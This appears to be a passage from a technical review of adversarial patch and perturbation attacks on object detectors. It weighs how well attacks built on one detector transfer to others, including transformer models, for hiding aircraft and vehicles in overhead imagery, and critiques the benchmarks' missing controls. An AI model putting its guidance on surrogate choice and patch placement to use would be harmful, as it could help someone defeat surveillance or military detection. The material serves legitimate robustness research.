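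Higher averages are harder to interpret. An average of 0.736 could mean that the detector found every aircraft with a confidence near 0.74, or that it found 14 with a confidence near 0.95 and missed four. The difference matters to an attacker who wants to hide a particular aircraft. With so few aircraft, small gaps between averages also mean little.

The same research group in Xi'an developed two of the attacks in the benchmark and reused some of its earlier results there, so the three papers aren't three independent confirmations.

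### Four ways to place a patch

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed the oldest of the patches in 2019 to hide people from surveillance cameras. Their method lowers the highest objectness score in the image. For overhead use, the patch goes on top of the aircraft.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduced AP-PA, an adaptive-patch-based physical attack. It lowers the average objectness of everything the surrogate detector still detects, so each optimization step uses all the aircraft in the image instead of just the most obvious one. The attack scales the patch to the aircraft's size. One version places the patch on the aircraft, and the other places it beside the aircraft.

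The contextual background attack (CBA) surrounds the aircraft with an adversarial pattern. In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) cut the aircraft's outline out of the patch and optimised only the pixels outside it. In the physical test, the model aircraft stands on the printed pattern.

These results for patches built on Faster R-CNN come from Mei and colleagues, except for Faster R-CNN's own score with AP-PA beside it, which comes from the CBA paper.

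| Victim | No patch | Thys | AP-PA on | AP-PA beside | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (white-box) | 0.996 | 0.752 | 0.503 | 0.968 | 0.264 |
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.350 | 0.473 | 0.947 | 0.037 |
| RetinaNet | 0.988 | 0.334 | 0.364 | 0.934 | 0.065 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.999 | 0.839 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.215 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.933 | 0.680 | 0.396 | 0.603 | 0.166 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.897 | 0.798 | 0.806 | 0.870 | 0.434 |
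| YOLOv5n (smallest) | 0.816 | 0.708 | 0.764 | 0.788 | 0.228 |
| YOLOv5x (largest) | 0.909 | 0.845 | 0.854 | 0.901 | 0.736 |

The Thys patch lowers the score of Faster R-CNN, the surrogate it was built on, by only 0.244, to 0.752. It lowers SSD by 0.646, from 0.996 to 0.350, a transfer rate of 265%. YOLOv5x drops only from 0.909 to 0.845, but because the patch was weak even on its surrogate, this small drop is little evidence of whether a strong attack would transfer to YOLOv5x.

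CBA is a better test of that, and it transfers to YOLOv5x, though not from every surrogate. A CBA patch built on YOLOv5n, the smallest model in the YOLOv5 family, lowers YOLOv5x's score to 0.198 and those of Cascade R-CNN and RetinaNet to 0.000. A patch built on YOLOv2 leaves YOLOv5x at 0.892, almost its clean score.

### Why the position matters

A patch on the aircraft covers some of the features the detector uses, while a patch beside it can only change the detector's response through the part of the network that takes in the surroundings. A single cell in a coarse feature map can cover a whole aircraft and the ground next to it, so a pattern that encircles the aircraft affects those cells from every side.

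Lian and colleagues based CBA on similar reasoning. They had observed that attacks work better when the patch is larger and closer to the target, and that the detector's attention maps highlight the background around an aircraft. CBA increases the patch's area and removes the gap without covering the target. Because CBA changes size and distance together, the benchmark can't show how much each contributes.

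The patch beside the aircraft does much better in digital tests, where researchers paste it into image files, than in the physical test. The digital tests measure AP, with each detector's result on clean images set to 100%. In their AP-PA study, Lian and colleagues found that a patch built on Faster R-CNN and placed beside the aircraft lowers SSD to 49.42% and YOLOv5n to 56.72%. In the physical test, the same combination barely lowers either detector's confidence. Losses in printing may be part of the reason, but the two tests also use different images and different measures.

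The more effective patch position depends on the victim detector. In digital tests, a patch built on YOLOv3 reduces YOLOv2 to 19.38% when placed on the aircraft and to 54.83% when placed beside it. Against YOLOv5n, a patch built on the same surrogate works better beside the aircraft, where it reduces the detector to 57.03%, compared with 75.36% on the aircraft. An attacker who chose the position by testing on one detector could easily choose the wrong one for another.

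CBA's digital and physical results are especially hard to compare because they use different placements. During optimisation and in the digital test, the patch sits beside real aircraft in the image, whereas in the physical test the target stands inside the pattern. In the digital test, CBA performs about as well as AP-PA placed beside the aircraft. With YOLOv5n as the surrogate, CBA leaves YOLOv5x at 69.1% and Faster R-CNN at 31.1%, while AP-PA leaves them at 67.5% and 40.9%. CBA's large advantage in the physical test may therefore come more from the aircraft's position than from a better pattern.

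### How much of the damage is occlusion?

The physical benchmark has a clean baseline but no random or plain patch for comparison, so its results for patches on the aircraft don't show how much of the effect comes from the pattern and how much from occlusion.

Lian and colleagues did include that control in the AP-PA study's digital tests, pasting patches of random noise onto the aircraft for ten detectors. SSD fell to 75.72% of its clean AP and Faster R-CNN to 81.42%, whereas all the YOLO models stayed above 94%. The next table shows the share of each optimised patch's damage that the noise patch also caused, calculated from those figures.

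| Surrogate | Victim | AP with noise patch | AP with AP-PA patch | Share of loss matched by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | YOLOv2 | 94.19% | 8.71% | 6% |
| YOLOv3 | YOLOv5x | 96.60% | 75.40% | 14% |
| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5x | 96.60% | 84.84% | 22% |
| SSD | Faster R-CNN | 81.42% | 30.98% | 27% |
| Faster R-CNN | SSD | 75.72% | 34.29% | 37% |
| YOLOv5n | YOLOv5x | 96.60% | 92.36% | 45% |
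| YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN | 81.42% | 68.88% | 60% |

Occlusion explains little of the damage to YOLOv2 but more than half of the damage that YOLOv2's own patch does to Faster R-CNN, so no single correction for occlusion would work for the whole matrix. The physical benchmark would need its own noise patches.

The AP-PA paper's main claim, stated in its abstract, is a drop in AP of up to 85.48% in the black-box setting. That figure is the gap between the noise patch and the optimised one in the first row of the table, where the victim is YOLOv2, by far the easiest detector in the set to fool. On YOLOv5x, by contrast, the best patch from another convolutional detector lowered AP by about 21 points more than noise did.

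Lian and colleagues ran no noise control for patches placed beside the aircraft, reasoning that these don't cover anything. But a bright square next to an aircraft could still disturb a detector, whatever its pattern. On a crowded apron, it might also cover part of a neighbouring aircraft. The same objection applies to CBA, which replaces plain tarmac with a vivid printed sheet.

The CBA patch built on YOLOv2 can serve as a rough substitute for the missing CBA control. Like the patch built on YOLOv5n, it is a vivid printed background, but it leaves YOLOv3 and all five YOLOv5 models within 0.02 of their clean scores. A strange background alone is evidently not enough to defeat these detectors, so nearly all of YOLOv5x's drop to 0.198 under the YOLOv5n patch must come from that patch's particular pattern.

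The same comparison is less reassuring for other victim detectors. YOLOv2's patch lowers Cascade R-CNN from 0.999 to 0.656, RetinaNet from 0.988 to 0.206 and RepPoints from 0.875 to 0.000. Perhaps almost any busy background would defeat RepPoints. If so, its zeros are very weak evidence of transfer, and RetinaNet's zero under the YOLOv5n patch is weaker evidence than Cascade R-CNN's. Testing plain and random backgrounds printed at the same size would be an easy way to settle this.

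### Do weak surrogates make weak patches?

Mei and colleagues suggest that YOLOv2 was a poor surrogate because a detector that is easy to fool gives the optimiser only enough information to defeat that detector, not a more robust one.

This is plausibly due to how the patches are trained. Both AP-PA and CBA compute their loss from the objects that the surrogate still detects. Once it detects nothing, that part of the loss cannot fall any further, and the patch stops improving. A robust surrogate would keep detecting aircraft for longer and so keep supplying a gradient.

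However, the group's measurements do not fit this well. SSD is also one of the easier detectors to fool, yet it is an excellent surrogate for CBA. SSD's patch leaves the other 18 convolutional detectors with an average confidence of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for YOLOv5n's patch and 0.64 for YOLOv2's.

The CBA patch built on YOLOv2 also failed to defeat YOLOv2 in the digital test, the conditions it was optimised for, leaving the detector at 62.6% of its clean AP. Patches built on Faster R-CNN and SSD did more damage, leaving YOLOv2 at 45.3% and 46.5%. A poor optimisation run seems a better explanation than the optimiser stopping early because YOLOv2 was too easy to attack, since in that case the patch should have beaten YOLOv2 thoroughly.

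How well YOLOv2 works as a surrogate depends on the attack. In the physical test of AP-PA patches placed on the aircraft, the patch built on YOLOv2 did more damage than the one built on YOLOv3 to 16 of the 17 other convolutional detectors. The patch's resolution can also affect transfer. Lian and colleagues compared AP-PA patches with 50 and 150 pixels per side, scaled to cover the same share of the aircraft. In the digital test, the coarser patch built on YOLOv2 left Faster R-CNN at 68.88% and SSD at 47.80%. The finer one left them at 14.64% and 10.77%, lower than they scored against patches of either resolution built on those two detectors themselves.

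Each cell in these matrices appears to come from a single optimised patch. Repeating the optimisation from several random starting points would show how much of the difference between surrogates is due to the detector and how much to the starting point. Without those repeats, the ranking of surrogates is much less reliable than it looks from scores reported to three decimal places.

A patch made for another detector can do more damage than a white-box patch. VarifocalNet scores 0.438 with its own CBA patch and 0.039 with SSD's. Faster R-CNN scores 0.264 with its own patch and 0.000 with SSD's. Low-quality patches can therefore make a detector look more robust than it is, even when the attacker has full access to it.

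### Changing the pixels of the objects themselves

An attack can also make small changes to the image file instead of adding a patch. *FFA* (Foreground Feature Approximation, 2024) tests whether these changes transfer better when they act on the backbone's features. It covers seven detectors that draw tilted boxes, and its main experiment uses 1,500 tiles from DOTA.

The attack first runs the surrogate on the image and keeps the boxes with a confidence above 0.75. It changes only the pixels inside those boxes. The researchers superimpose ten training images to make a blurred reference image with no recognisable object. They then alter each detected object so that its early backbone features resemble those of the same area in the reference image.

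The total loss is

L = L_feat + 0.1 L_pre + 0.1 L_per

L_feat is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of features, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. L_pre pushes the surrogate's labels towards "background" and its boxes away from the true positions. L_per penalises visible change. The attack lowers the loss a little in each of 50 steps.

Oriented R-CNN, Gliding Vertex, RoI Transformer and ReDet are two-stage detectors, while S²A-Net, Rotated RetinaNet and Rotated FCOS have one stage. RoI Transformer is convolutional despite its name, which refers to a step that rotates candidate regions. *FFA* lists ResNet-50 as the backbone of all seven. In the table, rows are surrogates, columns are victims, and values are mAP in percent.

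| Surrogate | Oriented R-CNN | Gliding Vertex | RoI Transformer | ReDet | S²A-Net | Rotated RetinaNet | Rotated FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.1 | 80.9 | 87.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 77.6 |
| Oriented R-CNN | 3.3 | 14.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 20.5 | 19.1 | 19.8 |
| Gliding Vertex | 27.2 | 21.6 | 30.5 | 52.8 | 29.5 | 25.7 | 30.6 |
| RoI Transformer | 31.9 | 26.2 | 18.0 | 55.0 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
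| ReDet | 50.2 | 50.6 | 53.0 | 19.6 | 53.4 | 59.7 | 56.2 |
| S²A-Net | 39.3 | 38.9 | 47.8 | 55.4 | 4.5 | 43.6 | 48.2 |
| Rotated RetinaNet | 49.3 | 47.1 | 45.8 | 44.9 | 51.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Rotated FCOS | 35.1 | 40.5 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 38.2 | 46.3 | 9.2 |

Every surrogate damages every victim, as one would expect from their shared backbone, but the amount varies widely. Oriented R-CNN's perturbation leaves the other six detectors at 20.5% on average, while ReDet's leaves the other six at 53.9%. Gliding Vertex falls further under Oriented R-CNN's perturbation (14.2%) than under its own (21.6%). Unlike the other six, ReDet is designed so that its features rotate with the image. That could make its gradients less like the others', but *FFA* doesn't test this.

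The choice of surrogate matters far more here than the choice of attack. With Oriented R-CNN as the surrogate, the six victims average 30.0% under the older TOG attack and 23.2% under LGP, which also concentrates its changes on the objects. The LGP average is only 2.7 points above that of FFA. Replacing Oriented R-CNN with ReDet raises the victims' average by 33 points.

The comparison with LGP isn't quite fair, because *FFA* doesn't hold the two attacks to the same perturbation budget. With Oriented R-CNN as the surrogate, FFA's changes score 0.85 on the paper's own measure of visibility and LGP's score 0.22, so larger changes may explain part of FFA's small lead. The paper also lacks a control with random noise of the same strength. The feature loss is supposed to produce the transfer, but the experiment that removes parts of the loss measures only the damage to the surrogate. In that experiment,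 the feature loss alone took Oriented R-CNN to 11.2%, and adding the other two terms took it to 3.3%.

The researchers also tried the harder task of making a detector report a specific wrong object. Using UCAS-AOD, an overhead dataset of aircraft and vehicles, they tried to get aircraft detected as basketball courts. Perturbations built on Oriented R-CNN lowered Gliding Vertex's score from 90.5% to 45.8%, and it reported 1,431 basketball courts in images where it had found 3,241 aircraft. Rotated RetinaNet reported 1,919 basketball courts.

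Vehicles were much harder to attack. When the researchers tried to get them labeled as running tracks, again using Oriented R-CNN as the surrogate, Gliding Vertex's score fell only from 82.3% to 65.1%. *FFA* attributes the gap to the detectors' lower accuracy on vehicles, since the attack relies on the surrogate's boxes. Vehicles are also smaller than aircraft in overhead images, so the attacker has fewer pixels to change. The two experiments also used different false labels, so they can't separate these causes. Still, a transfer rate measured on aircraft is probably too high for cars.

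### From YOLO to Faster R-CNN

Several groups have measured transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN, and their results disagree. In 2021, Lu and colleagues tested it on overhead images. They built an aircraft patch on YOLOv3, with a size that adapts to each aircraft, and applied it to YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The AP-PA study includes a version of the same test with a noise control. Its on-aircraft patch, built on YOLOv3, leaves Faster R-CNN at 35.35%, compared with 81.42% for noise, so the pattern itself clearly transfers.

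In the physical benchmark, CBA patches built on the five YOLOv5 models lower Faster R-CNN's score from 0.996 when clean to between 0.128 and 0.472. But *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of pedestrian detection with cameras mounted on infrastructure, found little transfer from YOLO models to Faster R-CNN. Patches built on YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time, while a patch built on YOLOv5 succeeded against YOLOv2 87.05% of the time. *AdvSerial* attributes the weak transfer to differences between detection heads and training objectives.

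That explanation may be right for those patches, but it can't be a general rule. On ground-level photographs, the whole-image attack in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* transferred well from YOLOv8x to Faster R-CNN, even though their heads also differ. The studies define success differently, and a whole-image attack can change far more pixels than a patch on a person's clothes. The disagreement seems to come more from differences between the attacks than from a fixed property of the two detectors.

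The YOLOv8x result is also one of the few results here on newer models, but it comes from everyday photographs, and the newer model was the surrogate. It doesn't show whether patches built on YOLOv5 would still work against an overhead detector based on YOLOv8. Even *AdvSerial*, published in 2026, used YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 as its one-stage victims.

### Stages, anchors and versions

The CBA matrix is large enough to check whether detector type predicts transfer. The next table averages its cells by type, excluding each detector's attack on itself. Lower figures mean more damage. The one-stage detectors are SSD, RetinaNet, TOOD and ATSS, and the two-stage detectors are Faster R-CNN, Cascade R-CNN and Mask R-CNN.

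| Surrogates | Two-stage victims | One-stage victims (not YOLO) | YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| One-stage (not YOLO) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Outside the YOLO family, the number of stages makes almost no difference. One-stage surrogates damage two-stage victims as badly as two-stage surrogates do. *FFA* also found little difference between one-stage and two-stage victims. Perturbations from its two-stage surrogates leave other two-stage detectors at 36.7% on average and one-stage detectors at 33.4%. Its two-stage surrogates did somewhat better than its one-stage ones, but mostly because of Oriented R-CNN, and ReDet was the worst surrogate of all.

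On ground-level photographs, *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* reports that the older attacks DAG and UEA succeeded more than 90% of the time on one-stage detectors but less often on two-stage ones. The paper's own attack succeeded 93.25% and 92.47% of the time. A gap between the two detector types can therefore come from the attack and would be easy to mistake for a barrier to transfer.

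Attacks also transfer between anchor-based and anchor-free detectors. Mei and colleagues class FreeAnchor, FSAF, RepPoints and FoveaBox as anchor-free. CBA patches from the eight anchor-based convolutional detectors outside the YOLO family leave these four at 0.06 on average, and leave one another at 0.14. Patches from the four anchor-free detectors leave the eight anchor-based ones at 0.12. *FFA* includes only one anchor-free detector, Rotated FCOS, which fell to 19.8% under Oriented R-CNN's perturbations, almost exactly as far as the two anchor-based one-stage detectors.

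Model version matters more, at least for CBA. Patches built on one size of YOLOv5 leave the other sizes at 0.23 on average, while patches from the 12 convolutional detectors outside the YOLO family leave them at 0.49. Patches from earlier YOLO versions lack this advantage. YOLOv3's patch leaves the YOLOv5 models at 0.45, hardly better than the non-YOLO patches, and YOLOv2's leaves them at 0.88.

Even that pattern depends on the attack. Thys patches trained on the other YOLOv5 models leave YOLOv5x at between 0.81 and 0.85, and those trained on SSD and Faster R-CNN leave it at 0.84 and 0.85. In the digital test of AP-PA patches placed beside the aircraft, the YOLOv2 patch did slightly more damage to YOLOv5n than any patch trained on another YOLOv5 model, so YOLOv5n shows no family advantage there.

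Transfer is also much stronger in one direction than the other. The CBA patch built on YOLOv5x leaves the 12 detectors outside the YOLO family at 0.08 on average, but their patches leave YOLOv5x at 0.61. Part of this gap probably comes from how robust the victim is, since similarity alone can't explain it. Mei and colleagues separately tested detectors with rain, snow, fog and four kinds of image noise. YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 took the top two places every time, though they also had the highest clean scores.

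Differences in image processing or in the variety of training images, rather than architecture, could explain YOLOv5's robustness. In the AP-PA study, the YOLO models came from separate code repositories, while the other detectors apparently came from a common toolbox, MMDetection. Training YOLOv5 and RetinaNet with identical data preparation, then repeating the CBA test in both directions, would show how much of the gap is due to architecture.

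## Do attacks carry between convolutional and transformer detectors?

Attacks built on convolutional detectors can greatly reduce the accuracy of detectors that use transformers, and in some tests they affect a transformer detector more than a convolutional one. DINO, which has a transformer in both the backbone and the head, has been the most resistant, but it was tested on ground-level photographs. The results on overhead images come from one detector with a transformer backbone and another with a transformer head.

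### A Swin backbone in the aircraft benchmark

One of the 20 detectors in the benchmark by Mei and colleagues has a Swin backbone. Their list identifies it only by its backbone, so its head may also differ from those of the others. Without a patch, its average confidence on the 18 model aircraft is 0.998, while the 19 convolutional detectors average 0.91. The next table shows average confidence in the physical test when patches made for one group are used against the other.

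| Attack | Swin, under convolutional patches | Range | Convolutional detectors, under Swin's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys | 0.94 | 0.886–0.978 | 0.69 |
| AP-PA on the aircraft | 0.96 | 0.915–0.993 | 0.57 |
| AP-PA beside the aircraft | 0.95 | 0.928–0.978 | 0.82 |
| CBA | 0.19 | 0.029–0.861 | 0.26 |

The first three attacks hardly affect Swin, but this is poor evidence of a barrier between convolutional and transformer detectors, because these patches are weak against Swin even when they don't have to transfer. The on-aircraft AP-PA patch built on Swin itself still leaves it at 0.867, and Mei and colleagues rank Swin as the most robust of their detectors to the Thys patch when the attacker has full access.

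CBA, which surrounds the aircraft with a printed pattern, is strong enough to test transfer. The white-box patch, built on Swin itself, lowers Swin to 0.022. The patches built on YOLOv5n and Faster R-CNN lower it to 0.029 and 0.129. The vivid background alone doesn't explain these drops, because the CBA patch built on YOLOv2 is just as vivid and leaves Swin at 0.861.

YOLOv5x, a convolutional detector, is a much harder target for CBA than Swin, a transformer. Patches from the 12 convolutional detectors outside the YOLO family leave YOLOv5x at 0.61 on average and Swin at 0.16. Testing only Swin and Faster R-CNN could therefore lead someone to attribute any difference to attention when it may have another cause.

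Patches also transfer from Swin. Its on-aircraft AP-PA patch did more damage to YOLOv3 and all five YOLOv5 models than any patch from a different convolutional detector, although it barely affected Swin itself. YOLOv5n scored 0.652 against the Swin patch and 0.704 against its own. This would fit the idea that robust surrogates make better patches, but Swin's CBA patch did not transfer unusually well, and each of these results seems to come from a single patch.

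Mei and colleagues judged Swin the most resilient detector overall in the digital tests. In those tests, however, the CBA patch sits beside the aircraft instead of surrounding it, so Swin's collapse in the physical test may depend on the patch's placement.

### A transformer head on DOTA

*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence about the detector head. It introduces LGP, a whole-image attack that *FFA* used as a comparison method. Many older attacks target a specific component, such as Faster R-CNN's region proposal network, so they can't use DETR-style detectors as surrogates. LGP needs only the boxes a detector produces before post-processing.

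For each true object, LGP picks five boxes that overlap it well and five with high scores. It then finds the best matches for those boxes after every change to the image, because a detector may shift to a slightly different box when the attacker suppresses the first one. The loss has three parts, which give the boxes the wrong size, move them away from the object, and push their labels towards "background". An extra term penalises visible changes, especially outside the objects, in place of a fixed perturbation budget. The attack runs for 50 steps.

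Li and colleagues tested transfer between three detectors on DOTA. Oriented R-CNN has two stages, S²A-Net has one, and AO2-DETR has a transformer head. All three use a ResNet-50 backbone, so they differ in the head but not the type of backbone. The table gives mAP in percent.

| Surrogate | Oriented R-CNN | S²A-Net | AO2-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.3 | 81.2 | 85.0 |
| Oriented R-CNN | 4.0 | 24.7 | 32.3 |
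| S²A-Net | 38.7 | 5.2 | 37.0 |
| AO2-DETR | 51.5 | 49.5 | 8.5 |

Perturbations from convolutional detectors affect AO2-DETR, a transformer detector, about as much as they affect other convolutional detectors. The perturbation from S²A-Net lowers AO2-DETR's mAP by 56% and Oriented R-CNN's by 54%. The perturbation from Oriented R-CNN lowers AO2-DETR's mAP by 62% and S²A-Net's by 70%. Transfer is weaker in the other direction, where AO2-DETR's perturbation lowers each convolutional detector's mAP by a little under 40%.

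Li and colleagues conclude that convolutional and transformer detectors have very different decision spaces, but their DOTA results support this only when the transformer detector is the surrogate. The perturbation from AO2-DETR transferred weakly even though it was larger than Oriented R-CNN's by FID, a measure of how much the altered images differ from the originals (0.416 compared with 0.268). The comparison has no random-noise control, which matters less for the asymmetry than for the total damage because all three victims received the same perturbations.

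The same paper repeats the test on COCO's ground-level photographs. LGP perturbations built on Faster R-CNN lower Deformable DETR's mAP from 60.7% to 25.8%, a relative loss of 57%, and that of TOOD, a convolutional one-stage detector, from 51.8% to 13.7%, a relative loss of 74%. The figures for perturbations built on Deformable DETR seem to be in the wrong columns, since its own white-box score appears under Faster R-CNN. Whichever detector each of the other two figures belongs to, both convolutional detectors lose only about a quarter of their mAP, so Deformable DETR also appears to be a weak surrogate for this attack.

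Combining two convolutional surrogates worked better. When Li and colleagues added TOOD's perturbation to Faster R-CNN's, Deformable DETR fell to 8.9%, compared with about 25% for either perturbation alone. They don't separate the effect of adding a second surrogate from the effect of a larger total change. Their DOTA figures for combined perturbations repeat numbers from elsewhere in the table and are probably misprints, so it's unclear whether the method helps against AO2-DETR.

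### Seven detectors on ground-level photographs

Winter and colleagues published the broadest comparison of whole-image attacks on convolutional and transformer detectors. They attacked seven detectors trained on COCO, using photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set. Their abstract reports "a significant lack of transferability to transformer-based architectures," but the full results are more mixed.

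The next table gives the percentage of clean mAP that each detector lost. CAA and EBAD used both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, and EBAD also refined its perturbations by querying YOLOv3. OSFD used one surrogate at a time. Figures in parentheses are for detectors that the attack used, so they don't measure transfer.

| Victim | Backbone | Head | Clean mAP (%) | CAA | EBAD | OSFD, YOLOv3 | OSFD, Faster R-CNN | OSFD, Mask R-CNN |
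|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | One-stage | 75.8 | (92.1) | (74.5) | (91.3) | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | One-stage | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | Two-stage | 79.3 | (95.7) | (72.5) | 90.7 | (95.7) | 89.8 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | Transformer | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | Two-stage | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | (99.4) |
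| YOLOX | CSPNet | One-stage | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | Transformer | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

DETR's transformer head gave it no obvious protection. Under CAA and EBAD, its performance fell more than that of FCOS, a convolutional detector with the same type of backbone. Under OSFD, the two did about equally badly.

The two mislabelling attacks, CAA and EBAD, reduced the mAP of Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone by only 15.8% and 17.1%. YOLOX, which is entirely convolutional, lost even less, so these small losses may not be due to the transformer backbone. OSFD, which distorts features, reduced Mask R-CNN's mAP by 85.5% and YOLOX's by 84.3% when built on YOLOv3. A Swin backbone may still help against CAA and EBAD, but it did little against OSFD.

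A bigger perturbation doesn't explain OSFD's advantage. When Winter and colleagues ran OSFD with YOLOv3 as the source model, it changed no pixel value by more than 7, whereas they allowed EBAD changes of up to 30. OSFD also scored lower than CAA on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference (0.19 compared with 0.31).

Transfer attacks were clearly less effective only against DINO. The best one reduced its mAP by 40.2%, using another Swin detector as the surrogate. The harm was also smaller than the drop in mAP suggests. The share of objects that DINO both found and labelled correctly fell by 18.5%, while its AP with class labels ignored fell by 43.4%. DINO probably still found most of the real objects but also reported many false boxes, which an analyst counting aircraft would have to remove.

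Winter and colleagues note that DINO and YOLOX never served as surrogates, which may partly explain why both look robust. The benchmark also has no white-box attack on DINO, so its results can't show whether DINO resists adversarial perturbations in general or only the ones tested.

### Patches on pedestrians

*AdvSerial* found a strong asymmetry between transformer and convolutional detectors, but in the opposite direction from LGP. It optimised patches for clothing and tested them on rendered pedestrians against backgrounds from roadside cameras. These cameras point down from a few metres up, so the images are closer to street photographs than to satellite images.

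| Surrogate | Victim | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | YOLO models | 74.10%–74.67% |
| YOLO models | Deformable DETR | 16.19%–61.90% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 3.81%–29.90% |

*AdvSerial* again attributes the poor transfer to mismatched heads and training objectives. But the YOLO patches worked better on Deformable DETR than on Faster R-CNN, even though both victim models have ResNet-50 backbones, so whatever limited the transfer was not specific to transformers.

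Part of the asymmetry may arise because some detectors are easier to fool than others, whichever detector the patch was trained on. Plain white, plain grey and random-noise patches succeeded 13% to 17% of the time against YOLOv2 but only about 6% of the time against Faster R-CNN. Without the same controls on Deformable DETR, it's unclear how much of the gap between it and YOLO has this cause.

The Faster R-CNN figures also call for some caution. Another table in *AdvSerial* gives a success rate of 79.24% for a patch built on YOLOv2, far above the highest rate in the transfer test. The two experiments may use different versions of the patch, but *AdvSerial* doesn't explain the discrepancy.

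In a separate experiment, *AdvSerial* tests patches built on YOLOv2 against three newer YOLO models of similar size. YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n have convolutional backbones, while YOLOv12n's backbone uses attention. The patch lowered recall, the share of people found, to 63.81% on YOLOv8n and 67.05% on YOLOv10n, but only to 92.38% on YOLOv12n. A rival patch, NatPatch, left recall at about 97% or 98% on all three, so the gap isn't due to differences in how well the models normally find people. Attention in the backbone is one possible reason for YOLOv12n's resistance, but the models differ in other ways too, and *AdvSerial* doesn't report a white-box attack on YOLOv12n for comparison.

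### Transformers under white-box attack

Transformer detectors can be vulnerable to white-box attacks even when attacks transfer to them poorly. Nazeri and colleagues used PGD to reduce the AP of a DETR with ResNet-50 to 0.070 on COCO and 0.034 on the driving images in KITTI. AFOG, which learns where in the image to concentrate its changes, also severely degraded DETR's performance when Winter and colleagues ran it with a large budget of 30. They left AFOG out of their main benchmark because it is sensitive to resizing, so that benchmark contains no attack designed specifically for transformers.

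Newer attacks target attention directly. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) targets the encoder, which refines the backbone's features in a DETR-style detector before the object queries use them. In the original DETR, the encoder computes how relevant every position in the feature map is to each position. The softmax function turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the encoder uses these weights to mix information from across the image.

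Suppose, with invented numbers, that a position on a ship gives four positions the attention scores 4, 1, 0 and 0. The first position then gets about 92% of the weight. If an attacker makes all four scores equal, each position gets 25%, and the ship's features become an average over the whole scene. If the attacker instead reverses the ranking, changing the scores to 0, 3, 4 and 4, the first position gets less than 1%.

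The attack first runs the detector on the clean image and records the scores Z for every position inside a detected box. It then constructs a corrupted version, Z*, and looks for a perturbation δ that makes the detector produce those scores:

minimise the average of (Z(x + δ) − Z*)², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This loss does not use boxes or labels. Jayasundara and colleagues tried four kinds of corruption: equal scores, a reversed ranking, a random shuffle, and moving the highest score to the least relevant position. With a perturbation budget of 8 and ten steps of PGD, each one reduced DETR's mAP on COCO to below 3%. The most effective reduced it from 42.1% to 0.97%, about a quarter of the mAP under the strongest earlier attack.

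The method also works on DINO, where each position reads from only a few sampled points. It cut the mAP of DINO with a Swin-L backbone, which had resisted transfer attacks so well, from 56.8% to 1.44%. The strongest earlier attack reduced it to 7.3%. Although these scores use a stricter version of mAP and different photographs from Winter and colleagues' scores, they clearly show that small perturbations can disable DINO.

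Jayasundara and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in attention itself, since four different corruptions all succeed. But the perturbation passes through the backbone before it reaches the encoder, so it may damage the backbone's features first. One could test this by running the attacked image through the network while forcing the encoder to use the clean image's attention weights. If detection recovered, the attention weights would be the cause; otherwise, much of the damage would already have happened in the backbone.

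### Transfer within the DETR family

Perturbations built on one DETR-style detector seem to work on others. Jayasundara and colleagues report that their attack transfers in both directions between DETR and DINO when both have ResNet-50 backbones. It also transfers better than earlier attacks. DETR and DINO use different forms of attention, so the attack doesn't depend on one particular form. But the shared backbone could explain the transfer just as well as the similar heads could.

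Nazeri and colleagues found that attacks transfer between DETR variants but have limited effect on Faster R-CNN. This agrees with the LGP results, in which AO2-DETR and Deformable DETR were poor surrogates for convolutional victims. It fits less well with Nazeri and colleagues' own FGSM test on KITTI, where perturbations built on a DETR reduced Faster R-CNN's AP by about a third. It also disagrees with *AdvSerial*, where a patch built on Deformable DETR worked well against YOLO.

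One possible reason is that a patch can change pixels by any amount and must work on many people in many poses, which makes it less likely to depend on the details of one detector than a faint perturbation optimised for a single image. The existing comparisons cannot confirm this, because the studies differ in their victim models as well as their attacks. A simple test would be to craft both types of attack on the same Deformable DETR and run them against the same YOLO model.

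### Which part of a transformer detector matters?

Jayasundara and colleagues suggest that attacks designed for convolutional detectors lose much of their effect on DETR-style detectors because these have no dense map of objectness scores and no non-maximum suppression to exploit. This makes sense for attacks that target those components, but it's a weak explanation for transfer in general. DETR's performance fell more than FCOS's under two attacks, and AO2-DETR was about as vulnerable on DOTA as the convolutional detectors it was compared with. DETR's design could even make it easier to fool. It learns to predict each object only once, so if an attack suppresses that prediction, there may be no other box to replace it.

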